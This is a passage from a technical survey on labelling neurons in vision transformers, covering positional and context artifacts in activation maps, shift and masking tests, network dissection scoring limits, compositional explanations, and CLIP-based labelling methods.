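a(i, p, x) = m(i) + s(i, p) + r(i, p, x),

where m(i) is the neuron's mean over all patches and pictures, and s(i, p) is how far its mean at patch p differs from that. If s accounts for most of the variation, the neuron is mainly positional, and subtracting s gives a corrected map. The correction is imperfect, because a genuine sky detector also has a high average at the top of the frame. Taking the averages over randomly shifted crops should reduce the problem. Using the split on single neurons is an extrapolation from its use on whole tokens.

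The remedies researchers have tried work on the features as a whole. *Denoising Vision Transformers* removes the artifacts from a finished model in two stages, and *What DINO saw* replaces the position embeddings with ALiBi, which weakens attention between distant patches.

### Context from elsewhere in the picture

Content several patches away can cause a token's activity even when the token has a normal norm and no positional bias. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe an SAE feature from a CLIP ViT-L/14 that they call "Despair". It activates only when the picture contains both spilled pills and a frowning face, but its most active patch is on the floor in the background, so anyone labelling it from its map would write "floor".

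Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand for ones whose most active patches lay away from the evidence that activated them. Such features were rare before layer 9 and rose to about 14 per cent at layer 22. Layer 22 of a 24-block model corresponds to block 11 of a 12-block model, so the problem affects the upper end of the range that is otherwise best for finding objects. The count is rough because the judgement is subjective, as they acknowledge, and the rate for MLP neurons may differ.

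CLIP is a particular concern because its training matches captions with whole images, never with single patches. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured the effects by finding the patch most similar to the class token and checking whether it lay inside the main object's bounding box. For ResNets, which have no class token, they used the average over all positions instead.

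| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

In the ViTs, the patch that best matches the image as a whole is usually in the background. Registers remove the high norms but don't make this less common, so a model can pass the norm check and still have displaced information. The pixels of the best-matching patches also don't seem to matter much. In a supervised ViT-B/16, hiding more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce accuracy, while hiding the least similar ones reduced it sharply. Shi and colleagues conclude that attention spreads information about the object into the background, starting very early in training.

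These scores show where information about the whole image is held, not where any neuron is active, so they can't be read as error rates for labels. They fit the finding by Kravets and colleagues that the most active token for a CLIP feature often lies outside the object the feature is named for.

Shi and colleagues tested two remedies. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 but cut classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Their own method, LaSt-ViT, builds the class token from only the most stable patches in each channel, and raised CLIP's score from 39.8 to 50.1. Both involve retraining, so neither helps someone label the neurons of an existing model.

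### Shifting the picture

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) introduces a test that needs no retraining. The test enlarges a picture to one patch wider and taller than the model's input, then takes one input-sized crop from the top left and another from the bottom right. For ViT-B/16, 13×13 patches have identical pixels in both crops and differ only in position and surroundings. If a map depends on what is in each patch, it should move with the picture.

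Outliers fail this test. Ro and colleagues compared the class token's attention in the two crops using earth mover's distance, the average distance attention must move to turn one pattern into the other. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, attention to outliers moved by 5.4 patches, against 2.5 for other tokens. In DINOv2, the figures were 7.0 and 0.6.

They then scored each SAE feature in the same way, using its maps for the five images that activate it most and dividing the distance by the diagonal of the shared grid. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, 7,247 of 24,576 features (29 per cent) scored above the cutoff of 0.14 and were classed as unstable. As a group, the unstable features were about 50 times as active on outliers as on other tokens. Removing the stable features from the patch tokens cut a segmentation score from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the unstable ones left it at 26.0. This is good evidence that the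 distance score identifies which features carry local information. The 29 per cent comes from CLIP's last layer, where mixing is heaviest, so the share may be lower in earlier blocks.

The same calculation should work on an MLP neuron's map once the small negative values are set to zero. But a shift of one patch will miss most positional units. A bright spot fixed to one place in the frame moves by one patch diagonally relative to the content, which gives a score of

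√2 / (13√2) ≈ 0.08,

well under the cutoff. With a shift of four patches, the shared grid is 10×10 and the score rises to about 0.4, so it makes sense to run both. A context-driven unit can also pass if its activity lands on the same background patch each time.

### Covering part of the picture

To find out what drives a bright patch p, one can cover a region R and run the network again:

Δ(R) = a(i, p; x) − a(i, p; x with R covered).

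If covering an active patch barely changes the neuron's activation there, but covering a dog on the other side of the picture changes it a lot, the neuron depends on the dog. A quick version of this check is the first step of Ghiasi and colleagues' masking test, which blacks out all the inactive patches. If the active patches then lose their activation, they depended on their surroundings.

Covering the object is also the way to interpret maps that are bright everywhere except on an object. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports "Elsewhere" features in DINO that have such maps and that the model uses for classification. Ghiasi and colleagues' grass-and-snow neuron, whose map is dark over a wolf and bright around it, could be an "Elsewhere" feature or a detector for the surroundings. The label "snow" is much safer if the map stays bright over the snow when the wolf is covered.

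A black rectangle creates a uniform area, where outliers tend to form, so the cover might change the map for reasons unrelated to what it hides. Repeating the test with a blurred or textured cover, and checking the norms each time, would guard against this.

Attribution methods estimate the effect of every patch at once by tracing a unit's activation back through the network. Han and colleagues tested one by adding patches to a blank image in order of their estimated importance. This restored a feature's activation much faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active. A follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), uses the regions found by attribution, instead of the bright patches, to establish what a feature means. Attribution maps can also replace activation maps in dissection, but they need a backward pass for every unit and image.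 With 36,864 neurons, it is more practical to reserve them for neurons that fail a shift or covering test.

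## Labelling a unit by comparing its map with segmentation masks

A unit can be labelled once its map passes the shift and covering tests. Network dissection needs only small changes to work on patch tokens. Interpreting the scores is harder, because the threshold and patch size both limit how high a score can go, so a good detector can have an IoU of only 0.09.

### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues built Broden ("Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset") by merging five existing collections. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts, while Pascal-Context added more objects and Pascal-Part added more parts. Materials came from OpenSurfaces and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. Software then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

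| Category | Classes | Average pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to more than Broden's 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", left out 29 general words such as "machine", and kept only labels with at least ten pictures. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels cover only the pixels that show the concept, but scene and texture labels cover the whole picture.

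The method can only label a unit with a word from the dataset. Zhou and colleagues show an AlexNet unit that people described as "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk", and another that people described as "windows" and the method labelled "chequered".

### From patch values to a label

The first step is to run every picture through the network and save each MLP neuron's value, after the GELU, at every patch, excluding the class token and any registers. If the model's preprocessing resizes or crops the pictures, the masks need the same changes. For one block of ViT-B/16 and 10,000 pictures, this gives about six billion values, or 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. Maps enlarged to 224×224 pixels would take 256 times as much space, so it is better to store the small grids and enlarge them a batch at a time.

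Each neuron then needs a threshold T(i). Bau and colleagues set it so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5 per cent of all positions in the probing set. For patch tokens, this becomes

P(a(i, p, x) > T(i)) = 0.005,

where p runs over all patches and x over all pictures. A separate threshold for each neuron means that it doesn't matter whether a neuron's values are generally large or small. In ViT-B/16, 0.5 per cent of the positions is about one patch per picture (0.98 out of 196), but only on average. A train detector might be active at 50 patches in one picture out of 50, and at none in the others. Outlier tokens should stay out of this calculation, because a neuron that responds to them could use up its whole 0.5 per cent there.

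The next step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the mask. Bau and colleagues used bilinear interpolation and placed each value at the centre of the unit's receptive field. For a patch token, the natural place is the centre of the patch. Some software instead places the grid's corner values at the corners of the image, which shifts the outermost values by half a patch, or eight pixels for a 16-pixel patch.

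Pixels at or above the threshold count as active. Let M(i, x) be the active pixels of neuron i in picture x, and L(c, x) the pixels with label c. The score is

IoU(i, c) = Σₓ |M(i, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σₓ |M(i, x) ∪ L(c, x)|.

The sums run over the dataset before the division, so activity in pictures without dogs lowers a dog detector's score. This is an advantage over looking only at the pictures that activate a unit most. Zhou and colleagues found that some random mixtures of units looked like consistent head detectors in their top pictures but scored lower over the whole dataset. The sums leave out pictures with no labels in the concept's category, so a close-up from the texture collection, which has no object labels, can't count against "dog".

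The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU, if that score exceeds a cut-off. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) changed several of these settings but kept the cut-off.

| | 2017 papers | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Active share | Top 0.5% of grid positions | Top 1% of positions after upsampling |
| Source of the masks | Broden | A trained segmentation model |
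| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| Cut-off for a label | IoU above 0.04 | IoU above 0.04 |

According to the 2017 papers, moving the cut-off changes the number of units that count as detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This ranking may not stay the same when one of the networks is a transformer.

### Interpolation and negative values

Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a weighted average of the values at the four nearest patch centres, and this can change how much of the picture is active. Take one patch with value a, surrounded by patches at zero, and let r = T/a be the threshold as a fraction of that value. After interpolation, the region above the threshold has an area of

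4(1 − r + r ln r) patches.

If the patch's value is only just above the threshold, the region almost disappears after interpolation. The region covers 0.61 of a patch when the value is twice the threshold, one whole patch at about 2.6 times, and 2.7 patches at ten times. The 2017 papers set the threshold on the small grid and then interpolated, so the active share of the pixels can differ considerably from 0.5 per cent. Setting the threshold after upsampling, as in the 2020 revision, keeps the share fixed. Giving every pixel the value of its own patch also keeps it fixed and takes less computing, but leaves blocky edges.

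The networks in the 2017 papers used ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero, whereas GELU can output values as low as about −0.17. These negative values slightly shrink the active regions when the map is interpolated. With a patch at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the edge of the region lies halfway to a neighbour at zero, but only 43 per cent of the way to a neighbour at −0.17. Setting negative values to zero before interpolating avoids this.

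The problem is more serious for neurons that are positive at fewer than 0.5 per cent of the patches, because their threshold falls just below zero, where GELU does not preserve order. An input of −0.75 gives an output of −0.17, but an input of −5 gives a higher output, almost exactly zero. The top 0.5 per cent would then include the patches where the neuron's input is most strongly negative, which are the patches least like whatever it detects. A neuron whose threshold is not clearly above zero should either get no label or have its threshold calculated from its positive values alone.

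### Why the cut-off is so low

Suppose that a concept fills 5 per cent of the pixels in the probing set and a neuron is active on 0.5 per cent. Even if every active pixel lies on the concept, the intersection is 0.5 per cent of the pixels and the union is 5 per cent, so the IoU cannot exceed

0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1.

More generally, if q is the active share of the pixels and f is the concept's share,

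IoU ≤ min(q, f) / max(q, f).

Both shares are measured over the images that count for that concept. The limit reaches 1 only when the two areas are equal. For the concept in the example, raising the active share from 0.5 to 1 per cent doubles the limit from 0.1 to 0.2, so scores from the 2017 papers and the 2020 revision are not on the same scale.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best units shown reach an IoU of only about 0.3. The 2017 papers indeed give no reason for the cut-off, but it can be demanding. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the pixels, a neuron that scores 0.04 has 42 per cent of its active area on the concept, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

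A fixed cut-off treats large and small concepts differently. If a concept fills 0.5 per cent of the pixels, a neuron can reach the 0.04 cut-off with 8 per cent of its active area on that concept. With a top-0.5% activation threshold, a concept that fills more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels can't pass, which could rule out a very common colour. Dividing each score by the highest score possible for that concept would help with large concepts, but it could change which label scores best.

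A unit with a low score can still be useful. In the 2020 revision, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network trained to recognise places, matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. Bau and colleagues then used the unit's peak activation to classify images from ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. It separated the two aeroplane classes from all the others with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

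Scene and texture labels cover the whole picture, which puts another limit on a neuron's score. A neuron that is active on a fifth of every kitchen photograph, and nowhere else, can score at most 0.2 for "kitchen". The nearly uniform maps that Ghiasi and colleagues saw in the last block of ViT-B/16 would fit such labels much better. If a ViT's labels shift from objects to scenes in the last block, the shape of the maps may partly explain why.

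### How patch size limits the score

Take an object of 24×24 pixels whose top left corner lies exactly at the corner of a 16-pixel patch. It fills one patch, half of two others and a quarter of a fourth. If only whole patches can be active, these are the best available choices:

| Active patches | Object pixels covered | Pixels in the union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full patch | 256 | 576 | 0.44 |
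| The full patch and one half-filled patch | 384 | 704 | 0.55 |
| The full patch and both half-filled patches | 512 | 832 | 0.62 |
| All four patches | 576 | 1,024 | 0.56 |

Even a perfect detector therefore can't score above 0.62 on this object. If the object is centred on a patch instead, the limit drops to 0.44.

The best possible score depends on the size of the grid cells. With the object aligned to a corner as before, it is 1.00 for 8-pixel cells, 0.73 for the 14-pixel patches of ViT-L/14, and 0.56 for 32-pixel cells, as in the last stage of ResNet-50. A difference between scores of 0.56 and 0.73 could therefore come entirely from the grids. The effect is smaller for large objects because their edges make up less of their area.

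Interpolation raises these limits because the edge of the active region can then fall inside a patch. If the neuron's value at each patch matched the fraction of the patch covered by the object, interpolation with the best possible threshold would raise the limit from 0.62 to about 0.78. In practice, the threshold is set from the whole dataset, so it won't be ideal for any one object.

Another option is to shrink the mask to the patch grid instead of enlarging the map. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), a study of what can be learned about a picture from its patch tokens, counts a token as part of the object if more than half of its patch's pixels lie inside the mask. A perfect detector can then score 1 on any grid, but small objects can lose much of their area or disappear. The 24×24 object in the example shrinks to a single patch, because the two half-filled patches don't count. A 20×20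 object centred on a patch corner disappears, since it fills only 39 per cent of each of the four patches.

Comparing a ViT with a convolutional network is safer when both use the same grid. ViT-B/16 has the same 14×14 grid as stage conv4_x of ResNet-50. Averaging blocks of 2×2 patches gives a 7×7 grid that matches the final stage, although it discards some of the ViT's detail. The share of pixels that are active must also be the same for both networks.

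### Labels that combine several concepts

To describe polysemantic neurons more fully, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the one-word label with a formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which starts from the best single concepts, extends each by one concept, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats.

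They tested this on the 512 units in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The average IoU was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten. One unit, labelled "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05. This rose to 0.12 with a three-concept formula and to 0.17 with a ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, a concept that Broden lacks.

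Part of this improvement is nearly automatic, because the search selects formulas that raise the score. OR also raises the maximum possible IoU. If a neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels, a type of sports ground that fills 0.05 per cent can score at most 0.1, but ten such types joined by OR could in principle reach 1. A long chain of ORs is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent described a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent included unrelated things. One of the meaningful formulas was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails.

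The search works on binary maps, so it can take patch maps without changes. A long enough formula will fit almost any map to some extent, so randomly rotated neurons would make a good control.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's values into several ranges and finds a formula for each, instead of looking only at the highest values. Beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard a concept that scores poorly alone but would work well in combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula within the usual rules for building them. They found that 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search were not the best when concepts overlapped. Concepts overlap everywhere in Broden, where every pixel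 has a colour as well as any other labels. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only convolutional networks and left transformers to future work.

### Masks from segmentation models

Drawing masks by hand is slow, and existing collections of masks cover a limited range of subjects. The 2020 revision of network dissection took its masks from a segmentation model, but that model could segment only a fixed list of concepts. An open-vocabulary segmentation model takes any word or phrase and marks the pixels that match it.

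*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) builds a labelling method on such models. The user supplies a list of concepts, the segmentation model produces the masks, and beam search finds the best formula of up to three concepts. If a label looks slightly wrong, the user can add missing concepts and run the method again. For example, one unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not in the original list, and adding that concept gave a better label and a higher IoU.

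They compared three sources of masks on two convolutional networks, one trained on places and the other on bird species. The table gives the average IoU for each neuron's highest range of values.

| Source of the masks | Places network | Bird network |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.070 | 0.052 (on scene pictures) |
| Segmentation model with a fixed list | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Open-vocabulary model | 0.079 | 0.077 |

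On places, where good human masks exist, switching to the model's masks loses little. However, the two approaches shared only 56 per cent of their concepts in this highest range. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player", while others were errors by the segmentation model, which often mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines.

The bird photographs had no suitable human masks, so La Rosa and Gilpin also tried the bird network on annotated pictures of ordinary scenes. One of its neurons matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, although the network had never seen a pool table in training. That IoU is higher than that of the best detector for trains that Bau and colleagues display. A high IoU therefore doesn't show that the probing set is relevant to what the network learned.

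One hundred people also rated the labels from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the open-vocabulary labels scored 4.30 for relevance, against 2.59 for the fixed list. The fixed list scored higher on whether the concepts appeared in the active regions, with 3.83 against 3.32, probably because many of its labels were simply "bird", which is rarely wrong for a picture of a bird.

The scores from the other ranges show why IoU should be reported with other measures. For the places network, the lowest range of values had an average IoU of about 0.21, much higher than the 0.079 for the highest range, although its labels were mostly default answers such as "person". Low values cover much more of each picture, so they overlap more with any common concept. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore also report activation coverage, the share of the active area that lies on the concept, and detection accuracy, the share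 of the concept's area that is active. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the pixels, a neuron active on a tenth of that area and nowhere else would have an IoU of 0.1, an activation coverage of 100 per cent and a detection accuracy of 10 per cent. The last two figures show that the neuron is precise but marks only part of the concept.

The IoU may be too high when this method is used to label CLIP's own neurons. CAT-Seg, the segmentation model in the main experiments, is built on CLIP, so it could make the same mistakes as the neurons it is labelling. Checking a sample against human masks would reveal this. CLIP can also label neurons directly, without masks, but it then scores whole pictures or crops rather than outlines.

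### Mask scores for transformer neurons

The closest published test on a transformer used a language model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied an image-captioning system. BEIT, a vision transformer trained without text, turns an image into 196 patch vectors. A single linear layer converts these into inputs for GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, which writes the caption. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for MLP neurons in GPT-J that turn visual information into related words. They call these multimodal neurons, a term that has a different meaning in work on CLIP.

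For each picture, they ranked GPT-J's neurons by their estimated effect on the first noun in the caption, multiplying each neuron's value by the gradient of the noun's score. They then arranged a neuron's values at the 196 patches in a 14×14 grid and enlarged it to 224×224 pixels with bilinear interpolation. They marked the top 5 per cent of values as active and calculated the IoU between the active area and object masks from COCO, a large set of annotated everyday photographs. In all 12 categories they tested, the selected neurons matched the object better than random neurons from the same layers did.

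This is good evidence that mask comparison can work on transformer MLP neurons with a GELU. But the neurons belong to a language model that receives its patches from a ViT, so we can't infer from this how many neurons inside the ViT would match a mask. The selected neurons had also already shown an effect on a word for something in the picture, which made a match more likely. Marking 5 per cent of each picture means about ten patches are always active, even if the neuron barely responds. An object that fills a fifth of the picture can then score at most 0.25. These scores can't be compared with those from Bau and colleagues, who use one threshold for the whole dataset.

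*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) maps neurons in other multimodal language models in almost the same way, using bilinear interpolation and a threshold at the 95th percentile, and overlays the result on the image to show where the neurons are active. Kaltampanidis et al. (2025), in *Which Direction to Choose?*, combine Broden with the patch tokens of ViTs, but train a classifier for each concept on whole token vectors. Such a classifier can succeed even if no single neuron matches the concept.

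No published study appears to have compared the number of mask-matched neurons in a vision transformer with the number in a convolutional network. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates labelling methods, still describes network dissection as a method particularly for convolutional networks. Results for those networks depend on whether one counts matched units, distinct concepts or distinct concepts per unit. Among the networks that Zhou and colleagues dissected, ResNet matched the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), 407 of 512 learned directions in a ResNet-18 passed the 0.04 cut-off, but they matched only 269 distinct concepts, 165 of them scenes.

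An MLP block in ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons, six times as many as the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, so it would have many more chances to match a rare concept by accident. A fair comparison of how many neurons match concepts would use models trained on the same images, with the same probing set, grid and share of positions counted as active. It would also repeat the count after randomly rotating the activation space, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet.

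## Labelling a unit with CLIP when there are no masks

When no masks exist, CLIP's similarity scores can take their place. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses these scores to label neurons with any list of words and any set of unannotated images. The method is fast and works on any architecture, but it doesn't use the location of a neuron's activity in the image. Several later methods try to restore this information.

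### The three steps of CLIP-Dissect

In the first step, CLIP's image encoder turns each probing picture x into a vector I(x), and its text encoder turns each candidate concept t into a vector T(t). Their dot products fill a table with one row per picture and one column per concept:

P(x, t) = I(x) · T(t).

Oikarinen and Weng usually used the 20,000 most common English words as the concept set. The table doesn't depend on the network under study, so it can be reused for others.

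The second step runs the same pictures through that network and reduces each neuron's map to one number per picture, usually the average over all positions. The third step compares the neuron's list of numbers with each column of the table and picks the concept whose column matches best.

The method used to compare them greatly affects accuracy. Averaged over four probing sets, cosine similarity found the right label for only 10.4 per cent of a ResNet-50's final-layer neurons, while Oikarinen and Weng's own measure, soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), found it for 76.8 per cent. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron.

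SoftWPMI starts by turning each row of the table into probabilities,

p(t | x) = exp(a · P(x, t)) / Σₛ exp(a · P(x, s)),

where s runs over all the concepts and a = 10. Each picture also has a weight w(i, x) between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance that it is an example of whatever neuron i detects. The fit between the neuron and a concept is

F(i, t) = Πₓ [1 − w(i, x) + w(i, x) · p(t | x)].

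A picture with weight 0 multiplies the fit by 1 and so has no effect, while a picture with weight 1 multiplies it by p(t | x). For a layer of K neurons, the score is

score(i, t) = log F(i, t) − λ log[(1/K) Σⱼ F(j, t)].

The second term is the base rate, or how well the concept fits the layer's neurons on average. It lowers the scores of words that fit almost anything. Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1.

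### A worked example

In an example with three pictures, two concepts and a layer of two neurons, neuron A is active on both pictures of trains, and neuron B is active on the valley and the meadow.

| Picture | Similarity to "countryside" | Similarity to "train" | p(countryside) | p(train) | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train passing a field | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
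| Train in a valley | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Empty meadow | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.9 |

For neuron A, the fits are

F(A, countryside) = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55)(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.60) = 0.405

F(A, train) = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45)(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40) = 0.263.

On fit alone, "countryside" wins. But it also fits neuron B well, at 0.558, while "train" fits B at only 0.146. The averages for the layer are therefore 0.481 and 0.204, and with λ = 1 the scores are

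score(A, countryside) = log(0.405 / 0.481) = −0.17

score(A, train) = log(0.263 / 0.204) = 0.25.

The base rate has changed neuron A's label to "train", which happens when λ rises above about 0.5. Neuron B's label is still "countryside", with a score of 0.15 against −0.34.

A neuron's label thus depends on which other neurons are in the calculation. If most of the layer detected trains, "train" would have a high base rate and might not be chosen as the label even for a neuron that detects trains. A neuron scored by itself with λ = 1 gets zero for every concept, because its fit equals the base rate. It is therefore best to calculate the base rate over a whole layer, even if only a few neurons are of interest.

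In Oikarinen and Weng's experiments, the weights fell linearly from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and all other pictures had weight zero. This small decline makes the top picture count about 15 times as much as the hundredth. With 20,000 words, every probability is tiny, so the influence of a picture with weight w on the score is roughly proportional to w/(1 − w), which is 499 for the top picture and 32 for the hundredth.

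### Tests on ResNets and a ViT

In a classifier's final layer, each neuron stands for one class, so the right label is known. With ImageNet's validation pictures as the probing set and its class names as the concept set, CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 95 per cent of these neurons in a ResNet-50. This fell to 46 per cent when the probing set was CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, CLIP-Dissect got 58 per cent right and network dissection 44 per cent, although only network dissection used Broden's masks. Hidden neurons are harder to label, because training doesn't tie them to a single nameable thing and the concept set may not contain the right word.

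The method can correctly label a neuron with a concept that appears in none of the probing pictures. When the probing set was CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs, it still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. This works because pictures of other things resemble a given breed to different degrees. Network dissection can't assign an absent concept, since the IoU with that concept is zero. However, the CLIP method can also give a hidden neuron a label for something that nobody has seen it respond to.

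Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers whether each hidden neuron's label matched the ten pictures that most activated it. The workers rated up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of the two ResNets. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words, and scored highest in the earliest and latest layers. These ratings cover only a neuron's strongest responses. Many pictures sampled from the top 1 or 5 per cent showed things only loosely related to the label.

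Using CLIP to label all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 took just under four minutes on one GPU, while network dissection took more than four hours.

Oikarinen and Weng ran a much smaller test on a vision transformer, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They labelled its units and showed the most interpretable ones, but didn't measure accuracy. The units were coordinates of the encoder's output token vectors, not MLP neurons, and the paper doesn't specify how the values from the 197 tokens were reduced to one number. The clearest units seemed to respond to places, such as kitchens and highways, even though ImageNet's labels are for objects. This may be a real property of the network, but scoring whole images also makes scene names more likely.

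### How the label drifts from the part to the scene

CLIP-Dissect loses location information twice, first when it averages the neuron's map to one number and again when CLIP scores the picture as a whole. If a neuron is active only on wheels, the pictures that activate it most will be full of cars, buses and streets, and "traffic" may fit them better than "wheel". The map would show which label is right, but the method uses only its average.

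Oikarinen and Weng found errors of this kind in the early layers of a ResNet-152. Their method labelled a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". It completely missed a neuron that is active on white backgrounds. For these labels they pooled each map by its maximum instead of its average, so changing the pooling does not solve the problem. It changes which pictures count as the neuron's examples, but CLIP still scores everything in them.

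### Average, maximum or class token

Pooling still determines which pictures represent the neuron, and this is a bigger issue in a ViT because of GELU's negative values and the outlier tokens. The table gives three invented maps for the same neuron, each with 196 patches.

| Map | Average | Average, negatives set to zero | Maximum | Maximum, outliers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patches at 4, the rest at −0.1 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
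| Every patch at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One outlier patch at 6, the rest at 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 6 | 0 |

A good detector of small objects would produce the first map, but the plain average ranks it last because the slightly negative values at 194 patches outweigh the two bright ones. Even with the negative values removed, the average ranks a faint response across the whole image above a strong response to a small object. It therefore works better for neurons that respond to textures and scenes than for those that respond to small objects. The maximum has the opposite bias, and a single outlier token can determine the ranking unless it is removed first.

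The third option is the neuron's value at the class token, although the patch map can't confirm a label based on it. The class-token value is the right choice in the last block of a model that reads its answer from the class token, because the neuron's patch values there don't affect the answer. In earlier blocks, the patches and the class token can both affect the answer, and a neuron may respond to different things at each.

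Nobody seems to have compared all three on the same ViT neurons. For blocks before the last, a reasonable approach is to set negative values to zero, leave out outliers, and label each neuron twice, once with the average and once with the maximum. If the two labels differ, the maps of the top pictures should show whether the neuron responds to something small or something widespread.

### Showing only the active region

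A more direct remedy is to show the labeller where the neuron is active. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did this in a method called MILAN, which uses a trained captioning model instead of CLIP. For each neuron, they took the 15 pictures that activate it most and marked the regions above its 99th percentile of activation. Three people then described what the regions had in common. The captioning model learned from these descriptions how likely a person is to use description d for a set of marked regions E. A second model learned how common each description is overall. For a new neuron, MILAN searches for the description that maximises

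log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

with λ = 0.2. This is the same type of score as in CLIP-Dissect, with the fit and the base rate coming from trained models.

The descriptions cover about 20,000 units in seven networks. One is a DINO vision transformer, for which people described the first 100 MLP neurons in each of the 12 blocks. The collection is therefore one of the few sources of human labels for the kind of unit that has a patch activation map. Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on convolutional units only and tested it on the ViT neurons. Its descriptions scored 0.34 against people's on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Transfers between AlexNet and ResNet-152 scored 0.28 and 0.35, so moving to a transformer did not obviously reduce agreement.

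A score of 0.34 is hard to judge. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found that giving every neuron the label "depictions" matched the human descriptions better than any real method did. They attribute this to noise and disagreement among the annotators. The gain from 0.362 for MILAN to 0.382 for *DeViL* (2023), a later method trained on the same descriptions, therefore means little. Giving a model a mask also doesn't guarantee that it will describe the marked region. Hernandez and colleagues found that MILAN sometimes described the surroundings.

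Bai and colleagues' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses crops. It splits the neuron's map into bright and dark areas with Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that maximises

W₁W₂(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where W₁ and W₂ are the shares of the map on each side of the threshold and μ₁ and μ₂ are their average values. The method draws boxes around the bright areas, cuts them out, and adds the crops to the probing set. It then takes the pictures and crops with the highest average activation, captions each one with an image-to-text model, and has a language model condense the captions into five candidate labels. Finally, an image generator draws ten pictures for each candidate. The method picks the winner by how strongly the drawings activate the neuron and how much they resemble the original top pictures.

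Bai and colleagues kept the whole pictures because crops alone can mislead. One neuron's crops showed only blue, but the full pictures showed that the theme was water. Enlarging a crop to fill a ViT's input also changes the scale. If the crop is four patches wide, each original patch spreads over about 12 patches, and a neuron tuned to fine texture may not respond to the enlarged version.

In a user study on two ResNets, people chose a Describe-and-Dissect label as the best of four about half the time, more than twice as often as a CLIP-Dissect label. For ViT-B/16, Bai and colleagues give only examples, again from the encoder's output.

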